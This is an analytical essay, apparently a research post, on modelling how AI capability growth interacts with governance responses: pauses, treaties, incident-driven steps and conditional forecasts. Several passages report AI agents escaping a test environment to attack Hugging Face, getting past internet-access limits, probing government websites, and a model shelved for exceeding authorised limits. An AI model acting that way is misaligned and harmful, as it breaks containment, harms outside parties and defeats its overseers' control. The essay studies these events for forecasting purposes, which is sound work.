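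Suppose the 1,000-fold gate marks the loss of human control, and a four-year pause holds back training runs and efficiency while compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. When the pause ends, developers can immediately use 39 times as much compute. They then reach the gate after 1.2 years at the old growth rates, compared with 2.6 years without a pause. The four-year pause therefore delays the loss of control by only about 2.6 years. Governments also have less time after the pause ends to agree on a replacement for it. With a hazard of 0.3 a year, their chance of doing so before the gate is 30%, compared with 54% if they still had the original 2.6 years.

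Plan A's remedy is to make the build-up reversible. If the agreement collapses, the data centres built under it are to be destroyed, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat must stay credible when relations are worst, and by then the data centres may support much of the economy.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes a variant that limits compute itself. This would leave less compute to release and be easier to enforce, but algorithms would improve more freely than under Plan A. A reader of the announcement who favours this approach thinks it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. If efficiency grew 3x a year, the 1,000-fold gate would open after 6.3 years. For it to open after 15 to 30 years, growth would have to slow to between 1.6x and 1.3x a year, which is plausible if Whitfill and colleagues are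 right about how much research depends on compute.

### Models with part of the loop

In a fully coupled model, capability would change the hazard of each political transition, and the resulting regime would change the growth of capability. Each regime r would have its own yearly growth factors for compute, c(r), and efficiency, a(r). Effective compute E would then grow according to

change in ln E per year = ln c(r) + ln a(r)

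A simulation could update E every month, recalculate the hazards, and draw at random whether the regime changes. If it does, the simulation would use the new regime's growth factors from then on.

Several published models contain part of this loop. In Epoch AI's GATE, the user sets any cap on training. Whitfill and colleagues likewise take a slowdown in compute as given and calculate its effect on time horizons. Gan's model of a pause covers the other direction, in which growing compute ends the agreement, but it starts with the agreement already in place.

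The AI Futures Project has more of the pieces than any of these. Besides its timeline model, it has published a forecast of AI progress under Plan A, a model of secret projects and estimates of how the agreement might break down. A forecaster could connect them so that faster secret progress raised the chance of a collapse, and a collapse released the stored compute. The scenario assumes that the agreement is signed in 2029, so the forecaster would still have to supply a hazard rate for the signing.

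## Whether governance has followed measured capability

A gate leads to a rule change only if the measure crosses the threshold and someone with authority over the rules learns of the crossing, believes it, is willing to act and is able to act. If each of those last four steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, a crossing would lead to action only 41% of the time. The delays at each step also add up.

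### From measurement to action

It is often unclear whether a measure has crossed its threshold. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic had similar trouble assessing the risk from biological weapons. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies give better evidence, but developers have stronger models by the time the studies finish.

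Most of what officials know about AI capability comes from the developers, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. A member of Congress who read Anthropic's public risk report in August would not have seen the doubts in the private version. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it has withheld, and thezvi supports the idea. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators have not received all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

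Officials may not believe a company's report that its AI has crossed a capability threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies and accepts that it misses gains from letting a model reason before it answers. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from tests on its internal code. Officials may doubt a company's motives too, since faster research is a selling point to investors even though it is a warning to safety officials. In a share prospectus shortly before it went public, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold.

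Officials who accept the evidence may still not want to slow AI down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Amodei himself opposes a halt, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The same measurement could therefore make one government more likely to seek a treaty and another more likely to race.

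A willing government also needs legal power. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes Amodei's outline for a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. Congress would have to pass it first. OpenAI's proposal, published hours after Amodei's, includes no means of enforcement. Companies can act much faster because they already control their own models, so the speed of their responses is not a sound basis for forecasting how quickly a state would respond.

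### Governance steps since 2025

The table sorts twelve steps by what most directly set each one off.

| Date | Step | Taken by | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Capability threshold |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | EU | Calendar |
| 24 February 2026 | Pledge to pause withdrawn | Anthropic | Politics and competition |
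| 27 July 2026 | High-risk duties postponed | EU | Politics and competition |
| 2 August 2026 | Date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models | EU | Calendar |
| 18 August 2026 | Two-week pause in part of training announced | OpenAI | Incident |
| 1 September 2026 | "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access | OpenAI | Capability threshold |
| By 25 September 2026 | Wider pause for the most capable models | OpenAI | Incident |
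| 25 September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | US and China | Politics and competition |
| 28 September 2026 (reported) | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | Test of behaviour |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | US government and six companies | Politics and competition |
| 30 November 2026 | Next model delayed, 14-day wait announced | Anthropic | Capability threshold, in part |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that make it harder to steal a model or use it to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. A careful developer would act this way if it considered missing a dangerous ability much worse than a false alarm.

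OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra similarly. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for cyberattacks. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI thus restricted access to the most dangerous capabilities in response to the rating, but still began releasing Astra two days after the announcement.

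Incidents led OpenAI to take stronger measures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's records show that the working time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, growing faster after the July incident.

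In September, an agent in a training run got past limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. By the end of November, Webtekno could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

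OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit any of the four categories. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This result measured the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. A more capable model might pass the same test, so a gate on capability would not have predicted the decision.

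The EU's steps follow a timetable that legislators set in 2024. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They were reacting to AI progress in the form of a popular product rather than a test result.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, explains that an amendment moved them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 22-fold during the 16-month postponement for high-risk uses.

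The White House accord commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The US and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both agreements followed a summer of incidents and Amodei's call for a slower pace, so "politics and competition" is a debatable label for them. Relabelling them as responses to incidents would raise the number of incident-driven steps from two to four.

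Anthropic's November measures are the closest thing in the table to a response to METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised new safety measures in his reply to METR on 5 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Mathur adds that the company was moving more than 100 more employees to safety work. But Amodei had called for slower progress before METR published anything. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

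Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer normally brings a new model into its research every three months, and progress stops completely during the wait. A 14-day wait would make the two-year window in the treaty example about 15% longer and raise the chance of a treaty from 45% to 50%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise it to between 63% and 70%. The real effects would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models, and a rival not bound by the rule might take the lead.

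### What twelve cases can show

Companies took all three steps linked to a capability threshold, and each had already written the threshold into its own policies. This supports the idea that a threshold triggers action mainly when someone has committed to it in advance. None of the five steps involving governments followed a measured threshold, although most late-stage transitions, such as a treaty or a state takeover, require governments to act.

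Five cases are too few to conclude that governments ignore capability measures. Even if 45% of governance steps were threshold-driven, a sample of five independent cases would include none of them 5% of the time. These five are not independent, because three come from one EU law and the other two from one US administration in the same week. If they are counted as two cases, the true share could be as high as 78% by the same test.

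A list of steps also leaves out the occasions when a measure crossed a threshold and nobody acted. Estimating a hazard rate requires counting those occasions, and outsiders may not know about many of them. Timing is little help in finding causes, because AI systems passed so many tests in 2026 that almost any political decision came soon after a passed test. None of the twelve steps is a late-stage transition. Even if governments had never used thresholds for modest steps, they might use them when deciding on a binding halt, because the evidence would have to justify a much greater sacrifice.

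### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the February 2026 version dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

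This reasoning is plausible for a company acting alone, but it makes a pause least likely when competition is close, which is also when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's law, and fears that companies could meet legal requirements with documents that do not guide their real decisions.

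The November delay is a partial answer to the critics, because Anthropic postponed a training run though no pledge required it to. Six weeks is also substantial when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic decided for itself when to start the delay and what would end it, so such delays are hard to forecast.

In a timeline model, removing a threshold's consequence has a different effect from raising the threshold. If Anthropic's research threshold stays at a doubling of progress but no longer leads to a pause, the gate opens on the same date and the hazard of a pause after that date falls. Raising the threshold delays the opening. Suppose a measure is four doublings below the threshold and doubles every four months. The gate opens after 16 months if the threshold stays fixed, and after 32 months if people raise it at half the measure's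 growth rate. If they raise it as fast as the measure grows, the gate never opens.

Some changes are justified. Better tests may show that a threshold was too low. OpenAI's proposal for "evolving limits" would let AI become more capable relative to people as confidence in safety techniques grows. A change is easier to trust if the developer explained in advance what evidence would justify it. Otherwise, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer has learned something or just finds the old limit inconvenient.

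Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public record that keeps the original wording of safety goals the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". In February 2026, the company set a goal to match or outperform, by January 2027, the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding ways around its safeguards. It declared this goal complete in October and removed it from the current list. Readers can see that the company did not simply drop the goal, but they depend on its own assessment that it succeeded.

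### Risk awareness moments

A forecaster can also make a treaty depend on what people believe about AI, whatever convinced them. In 2023, a researcher studying a possible US-China agreement called the turning point a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Those people may be the public, or officials and others who shape policy. Their concern could come from an accident, a test result or an influential speech, and could build gradually.

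The agreement in the study would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous aims, and inspectors would check compliance. The researcher thought there was a 90% chance that this would require a risk awareness moment among policy elites in the US, China or both. One country might be enough because it could offer the other something in return for joining. The researcher put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40% if elites and the public in both countries became this concerned and advocates pushed hard for the agreement. This estimate combined a 60% chance that the US and its allies would agree on what they wanted with a 70% chance that they would then negotiate seriously with China.

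To estimate how long the negotiations would take, the researcher averaged the times for five groups of past agreements:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on major types of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
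| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power since 1945 | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The researcher lowered it to four, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. The estimate depends heavily on the nuclear inspection agreements, without which the average would be 3.3 years. All the groups consist of agreements that countries eventually signed, so they provide no evidence about how often negotiations fail. The 40% chance that serious negotiations start is therefore a judgement, where "serious" means that they would eventually succeed given enough time.

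These numbers give a much lower chance of a quick treaty than the hazard of 0.3 a year in the earlier example. The next table uses an assumed lognormal distribution for negotiating time, with a median of four years.

| Years available after the moment | Chance with a hazard of 0.3 a year | Chance from the 2023 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 2% |
| 4 | 70% | 20% |
| 8 | 91% | 38% |

Under the 2023 estimates, an agreement within two years is very unlikely, so extra time is worth much more early on. Slowing AI enough to extend a two-year window to four years makes a treaty about ten times as likely under those estimates, compared with about one and a half times as likely under the constant hazard.

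Later in 2023, another forecaster asked whether such an agreement could come in time. The forecaster considered only policy elites, because researchers disagree about how much public opinion affects US policy, and there was little data on what the Chinese public thinks about AI risks. After listing reasons for and against and weighting them by judgement, the forecaster estimated the probability that a risk awareness moment was already happening at 44% for the US and a little over half for China. If it had not yet happened, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would by 2026.

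The forecaster first guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, but adopted the earlier estimate of four because it rested on more research. Getting inspections fully working would take another 6 to 12 months. Overall, the forecaster estimated at least a 40% chance of having enough time, which is not the chance of an agreement. If serious negotiations had an independent 40% chance of starting, the chance of both would be about 16%. The forecaster also assumed that AI was more likely to transform the economy around the 2040s than within a few years.

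It is hard to tell whether the moment had arrived by late 2026. The heads of leading AI companies were calling for limits, and the US and China had started talking. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. But the president still opposed a slowdown. The definition requires only that extreme measures become possible, so their absence does not show that the moment hasn't come. A modeller would need something more observable, such as a vote in Congress or the start of formal negotiations.

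If the moment did come in late 2026, the 2023 estimates would imply about a 10% chance of a signed agreement by late 2029, within the 5–20% that *AI 2040* gives its plan. But Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, and the estimates imply almost no chance of an agreement within a year. Signing a treaty in time would therefore probably require domestic rules or company pauses to slow progress first, or much faster negotiations than in the past.

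### Warning events

People in AI governance often expect a "warning shot", a harmful event that stops short of catastrophe and persuades governments to act. Advocates of an immediate halt have examined how likely this is. They argue that a warning shot can work only if it happens while there is still time to respond. It must also be striking, sudden and unexpected. The public must blame AI and turn against further development, and advocates must have a workable policy ready.

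Many plausible disasters would fail at least one of these conditions. Investigators might never prove that AI helped create a pandemic, and even with proof, governments might invest in AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to connect to AI, but the most likely response would be to buy AI for defence. Killings by armed robots would shock people, but armies might want more robots to protect their own soldiers. Severe harm may not be enough either. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. Advocates of a halt have an interest in concluding that nobody should wait for a warning, but their conditions are useful whatever one thinks of a halt.

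The attack on Hugging Face met several of them. It was sudden, and OpenAI itself confirmed that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced a pause about five weeks after the attack. The White House accord came after 11 weeks, although the attack was only one of several possible causes. This warning event may have contributed to a quick government response, but the response was voluntary.

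A model can include warning events alongside a capability gate. If w is the number of such events per year and q is the chance that each leads to the transition, the total hazard is approximately

λ(t) = g(M(t)) + w(C(t)) × q

where g is the hazard from the capability gate. The event rate w depends on true capability C because only capable systems can cause some kinds of incident. An event can therefore reveal an ability that no test has measured, or that a company has kept secret. With two events a year and a 5% chance that each leads to a treaty, there is a 26% chance of a treaty within three years even if the capability gate stays closed.

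That calculation assumes that the tenth incident has as much effect as the first. If people got used to incidents and each had half the effect of the one before, the total chance would never exceed about 10%, however many there were. In the *Plan A* scenario, repeated shocks make governments more willing to act. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits the scenario better, since it paused more of its work after the September incident than after the July one, and within days instead of weeks. But OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems, which it could stop at once. A government would have to restrict companies that had done nothing wrong, and might wait to see whether the next incident was worse.

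## Estimating and testing a coupled model

Researchers have years of data on training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons for the capability track of a coupled model. They have much less evidence for the governance hazards, with only a few laws and company pauses to draw on and no cases of late-stage transitions such as a binding halt.

### Estimating a hazard from no events

Governments have not yet signed a binding treaty limiting advanced AI, but that is weak evidence about how likely one is. If the hazard of a treaty is h per year and governments could have signed one at any time in the past three years, the chance that they would not have done so is exp(−3h). The table also gives the chance of a treaty in the next two years if h stays the same.

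| Hazard per year | Chance of no treaty in three years | Chance of a treaty in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 91% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 45% |
| 1 | 5% | 86% |

By the usual 5% standard, three years without a treaty rule out only hazard rates above 1 per year. A forecaster who began with even odds on rates of 0.03 and 0.3 would now give 69% to the lower rate, a modest shift.

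A gate makes h even harder to estimate. The model rules out a treaty before the gate opens, so the absence of one in those years is not evidence about h. If the gate opened only three months ago, the same forecaster would have moved from 50% to just 52%.

When no events have been recorded, statisticians often add half an imaginary event, or a whole one, to the count. Over three years without a treaty, adding half an event gives a hazard of 0.17 per year, and adding a whole one gives 0.33. The chance of a treaty in the next two years is then 28% or 49%, and the data can't show which convention is better.

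A few real events give only a rough estimate of how often pauses happen. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after incidents. If those pauses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate would run from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. They were probably not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

Ordinary legislation offers more cases. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,233 policy measures and uses human-annotated cases to test how well language models predict whether a measure will pass, whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. The test cases date from 2024 or later, and the models receive only information from before each decision, though they may have learned some outcomes in training. Such tests are rare. The paper cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people or institutions, 15 of which judged their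 results by plausibility alone. The method could supply hazard rates for early steps such as reporting laws, but the record of ordinary bills is a poor guide to whether superpowers will agree to a treaty.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

Where there is no record to estimate from, a modeller can ask a panel for conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event if some condition holds, for example the chance of a treaty by 2030 if AI does half of AI research by 2028. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because officials have made little use of forecasts that don't show how a decision would change the outcome. Conditional forecasts also suit a gated model, because the condition is the gate and the modeller can calculate the hazard from the panel's answer. If a panel gave a treaty a 30% chance within two years of the gate opening, the implied hazard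 would be about 0.18 a year.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises one such exercise, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute of how large language models (LLMs) might help people make biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no conditions and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026.

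The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. If AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, the figure rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and governments made companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. A coupled model could use these figures directly, with one rate of harm for each combination of capability and regime. Over ten years at a constant rate, 1.25% a year gives a cumulative risk of about 12%, and 0.4% gives about 4%.

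OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists when the institute tested it with the biosecurity group SecureBio in April 2025, though most participants had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. An unconditional forecast built on the panel's dates would have been wrong by at least five years. The conditional forecast is still usable because a modeller can enter the new test result.

The forecast risk did not clearly rise after o3 passed the test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, then surveyed 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Their median forecast of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is loose. But a modeller who had applied the earlier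 panel's fivefold increase when o3 passed would have estimated a risk far above the later panel's median.

One possible explanation is that the first panel expected an AI that could answer virologists' questions to be useful to beginners as well. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices, run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had LLMs from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people. Such small numbers don't rule out a substantial benefit, and models have improved a great deal since.

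After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for its estimates if a later trial with newer models went differently. The median risk rose to 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% if half the LLM group succeeded. These estimates rise almost linearly with the LLM group's success rate, so the panel's beliefs resemble a very smooth gate more than a step. The estimates also depend on a measure much closer to real harm than a question-and-answer test.

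### Choosing what to condition on

A panel has time for only a few conditions, and most indicators would hardly change anyone's mind. To find the ones that would, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. In a conditional tree, each event branches into yes and no, and each branch has its own forecast of the final outcome.

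Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would update their forecasts if it did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, the average change in belief from learning the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 1% chance. An event with even odds that would move this to 1.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't changes the forecast by half a percentage point on average. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the forecast to 10% changes it by less than a fifth of a point on average, although it would be far more alarming if it happened.

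Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The highest-scoring questions were about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, and about AI systems depriving many people of access to things such as money, movement or voting. A question about restrictions on compute, the fifth most informative of the ten website questions, scored about a fiftieth as much as the top question from the interviews. The low score could mean the superforecasters thought restrictions would barely affect the risk, or that they were already confident about whether restrictions would come.

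Quick judgements by eight people about very small probabilities are weak evidence. Experts also preferred different questions, placing more weight on capabilities and on whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions. Still, the method would transfer easily to forecasting a treaty. A modeller could ask a panel how much a given time horizon, research speed-up or serious incident would change its forecast, and put gates only on the measures that substantially changed the forecast.

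The choice of panel may matter more than the choice of question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concerned experts gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, while a sceptical group of mostly superforecasters gave it 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. An average of such answers would match neither group's view, so a coupled model should run each group's numbers separately.

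The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to ask about policy. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts and others every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a 2026 wave that asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier wave on AI's effect on AI research. The restriction question is not conditional on capability, but the institute could link the two topics by asking for the date under a slow and a fast research speed-up. Repeating the questions would show whether policy forecasts change after a new measurement.

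### Conditions and causes

A coupled model requires an estimate of how one event affects another, but a conditional forecast describes only how the events are correlated. Suppose the US and China are equally likely to race or not to race. If they race, AI has an 80% chance of reaching some capability threshold by 2030, and a treaty has a 5% chance. If they don't, the chances are 30% and 20%. Suppose also that capability has no effect on the treaty in either case.

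A perfectly informed forecaster would give a treaty a 9% chance if AI reaches the threshold and 17% if it does not, because reaching it suggests the countries are racing. A modeller who took this difference as cause and effect would conclude that slowing AI makes a treaty more likely. In this example, slowing AI would not change the chance of a treaty unless it also ended the race.

The same problem affects the forecasts about safeguards. A world where large economies require DNA screening may also have more attentive governments and better public health, so part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% might be due to those. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, since governments may pass such laws because they have seen something frightening.

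More careful wording can reduce the problem. A question could specify why the condition holds, for instance that compute falls short because of an earthquake at a chip factory rather than because governments agreed to limit it. A panel could also forecast the treaty separately with and without a race. Active Site's trial avoids the problem for one link in the chain by randomly assigning access to LLMs. No such trial can test how capability affects whether governments sign treaties, so estimates of that effect will always rest partly on argument.

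### Grading the technical side

The capability track can at least be tested against events. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions for the rest of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, progress that takes 24 months in the scenario would take about 37. The scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027.

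The grade is 84% if one takes the median of all the individual predictions instead of first grouping them by category, though Lifland and Kokotajlo trust this figure less. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. That range puts the scenario's last milestone between about May 2028 and March 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work. Naam argues that data on real research tasks put AI much further behind the scenario.

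In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. A scenario can be late on most of its measures but early on the one its later events depend on, so a single grade is a poor correction factor for a gate.

Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave this acceleration less than a 4% chance. It also surprised people outside the project, such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who according to thezvi had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year. Earlier models of this family also erred toward slow progress. Astral Codex Ten notes that when Davidson added AI's help with research to Cotra's model, the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now looks late.

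One result outside a 96% range does not prove that a model is bad, especially when the result was itself inferred. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Political forecasts have been less accurate than technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It was wrong that AI would cause a great surge of propaganda and that the internet would split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete.

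In every one of these misses, the political change was weaker than predicted or did not happen. This might suggest that forecasters set the hazard rates for political change too high. But a scenario mostly describes things that happen, so grading it claim by claim can hardly reveal the political changes its writer never thought of. In a fairer test, forecasters would give dated probabilities for a fixed list of policies, and the whole list would be scored.

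### Keeping only the runs that fit

When something surprising happens, a modeller can discard the simulated futures in which it did not happen. Lifland and colleagues got their February 2027 date for the superhuman AI researcher this way, without changing the AI Futures Model's structure or parameter ranges. In the typical remaining run, AI's research judgement matches a median researcher's by September 2026, which is one reason the date is so early.

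This is a simple form of Bayesian updating. One advantage over drawing a new trend line is that the surviving runs keep all the model's other relationships, including how further automation speeds up research. They also show which combinations of settings could have produced the surprise.

The weakness of filtering is that few runs survive. Suppose a modeller simulates 10,000 futures and 4% pass the filter, leaving 400. If a further condition, such as having the right speed-up six months earlier, keeps one in 50 of those, eight remain. If their dates typically vary by a year, chance alone would shift the median of the eight by about five months. Running more simulations solves that part of the problem and takes little compute.

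Running more simulations does not help if the model lacks the real cause of the acceleration. Every run that survives the filter produces the acceleration through an unusual mix of settings the model already had. If the real cause was a new kind of training or a measurement error, no run includes it, and filtering attributes the acceleration to something else that may have quite different consequences for 2027.

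A strict filter also treats the observation as exact, although METR's range for the total speed-up ran from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose 96% of a model's runs have an AI speed-up of 1.2x in November, 4% have 1.7x, and the measured 1.7x has a typical error of 20%. A strict filter keeps only the fast runs. Weighting every run by how well it fits the noisy measurement gives the fast runs 16% of the total weight, and the median date hardly moves. The right weight for the fast runs is probably between 16% and 100%, because forecasters have other reasons to doubt that the August model gave fast progress enough weight. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, posted after Greenblatt's forecast, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in an exponential trend can move dates dramatically.

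A coupled model has to match political events as well as technical progress. If fast progress made a treaty possible a year ago and none has been signed, that is evidence for a lower hazard h. For example, if hazards of 0.03 and 0.3 per year were equally likely at the start, a year without a treaty changes their probabilities to 57% and 43%. A modeller who filters runs only on capability would keep many in which governments have already signed a treaty, and would therefore overestimate how readily they sign one.

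### What climate research does differently

Climate researchers have for decades faced a similar problem in combining stories about society with calculations about the atmosphere. They built the parts separately. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, are five accounts of how the world might develop, with projections including population and economic growth. A different set of scenarios describes physical forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance measured in watts per square metre. A third component states what climate policy a scenario assumes.

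Researchers then combine a pathway with a level of forcing and calculate what policies would be needed to reach that level under that pathway. Some combinations are infeasible. In the pathway dominated by regional rivalry, for example, the models could not reach the lowest levels of forcing. CFG used the pathways as one of its examples, but excluded implausible combinations by judgement.

The separation is worth copying. Timeline groups would publish capability tracks with no political response, scenario writers would publish regimes with stated effects on growth, and anyone could combine the two and see which part drove a result. The AI Futures Project already does the first half by making forecasts conditional on no slowdown. Climate researchers also do not assign probabilities to the five pathways, so people who disagree about politics can use the same physical results. Nardo sees something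 similar in *AI 2027*, which gives probabilities for dates but leaves open whether companies coordinate to slow down.

Climate models have a basis in physics that AI timeline models lack. Carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat whoever emits it, and researchers can test climate models against more than a century of temperature records. No comparable theory links effective compute to ability, and an AI system's measured time horizon changes when METR changes its tasks. AI can also speed up its own development, and governments may respond within months.

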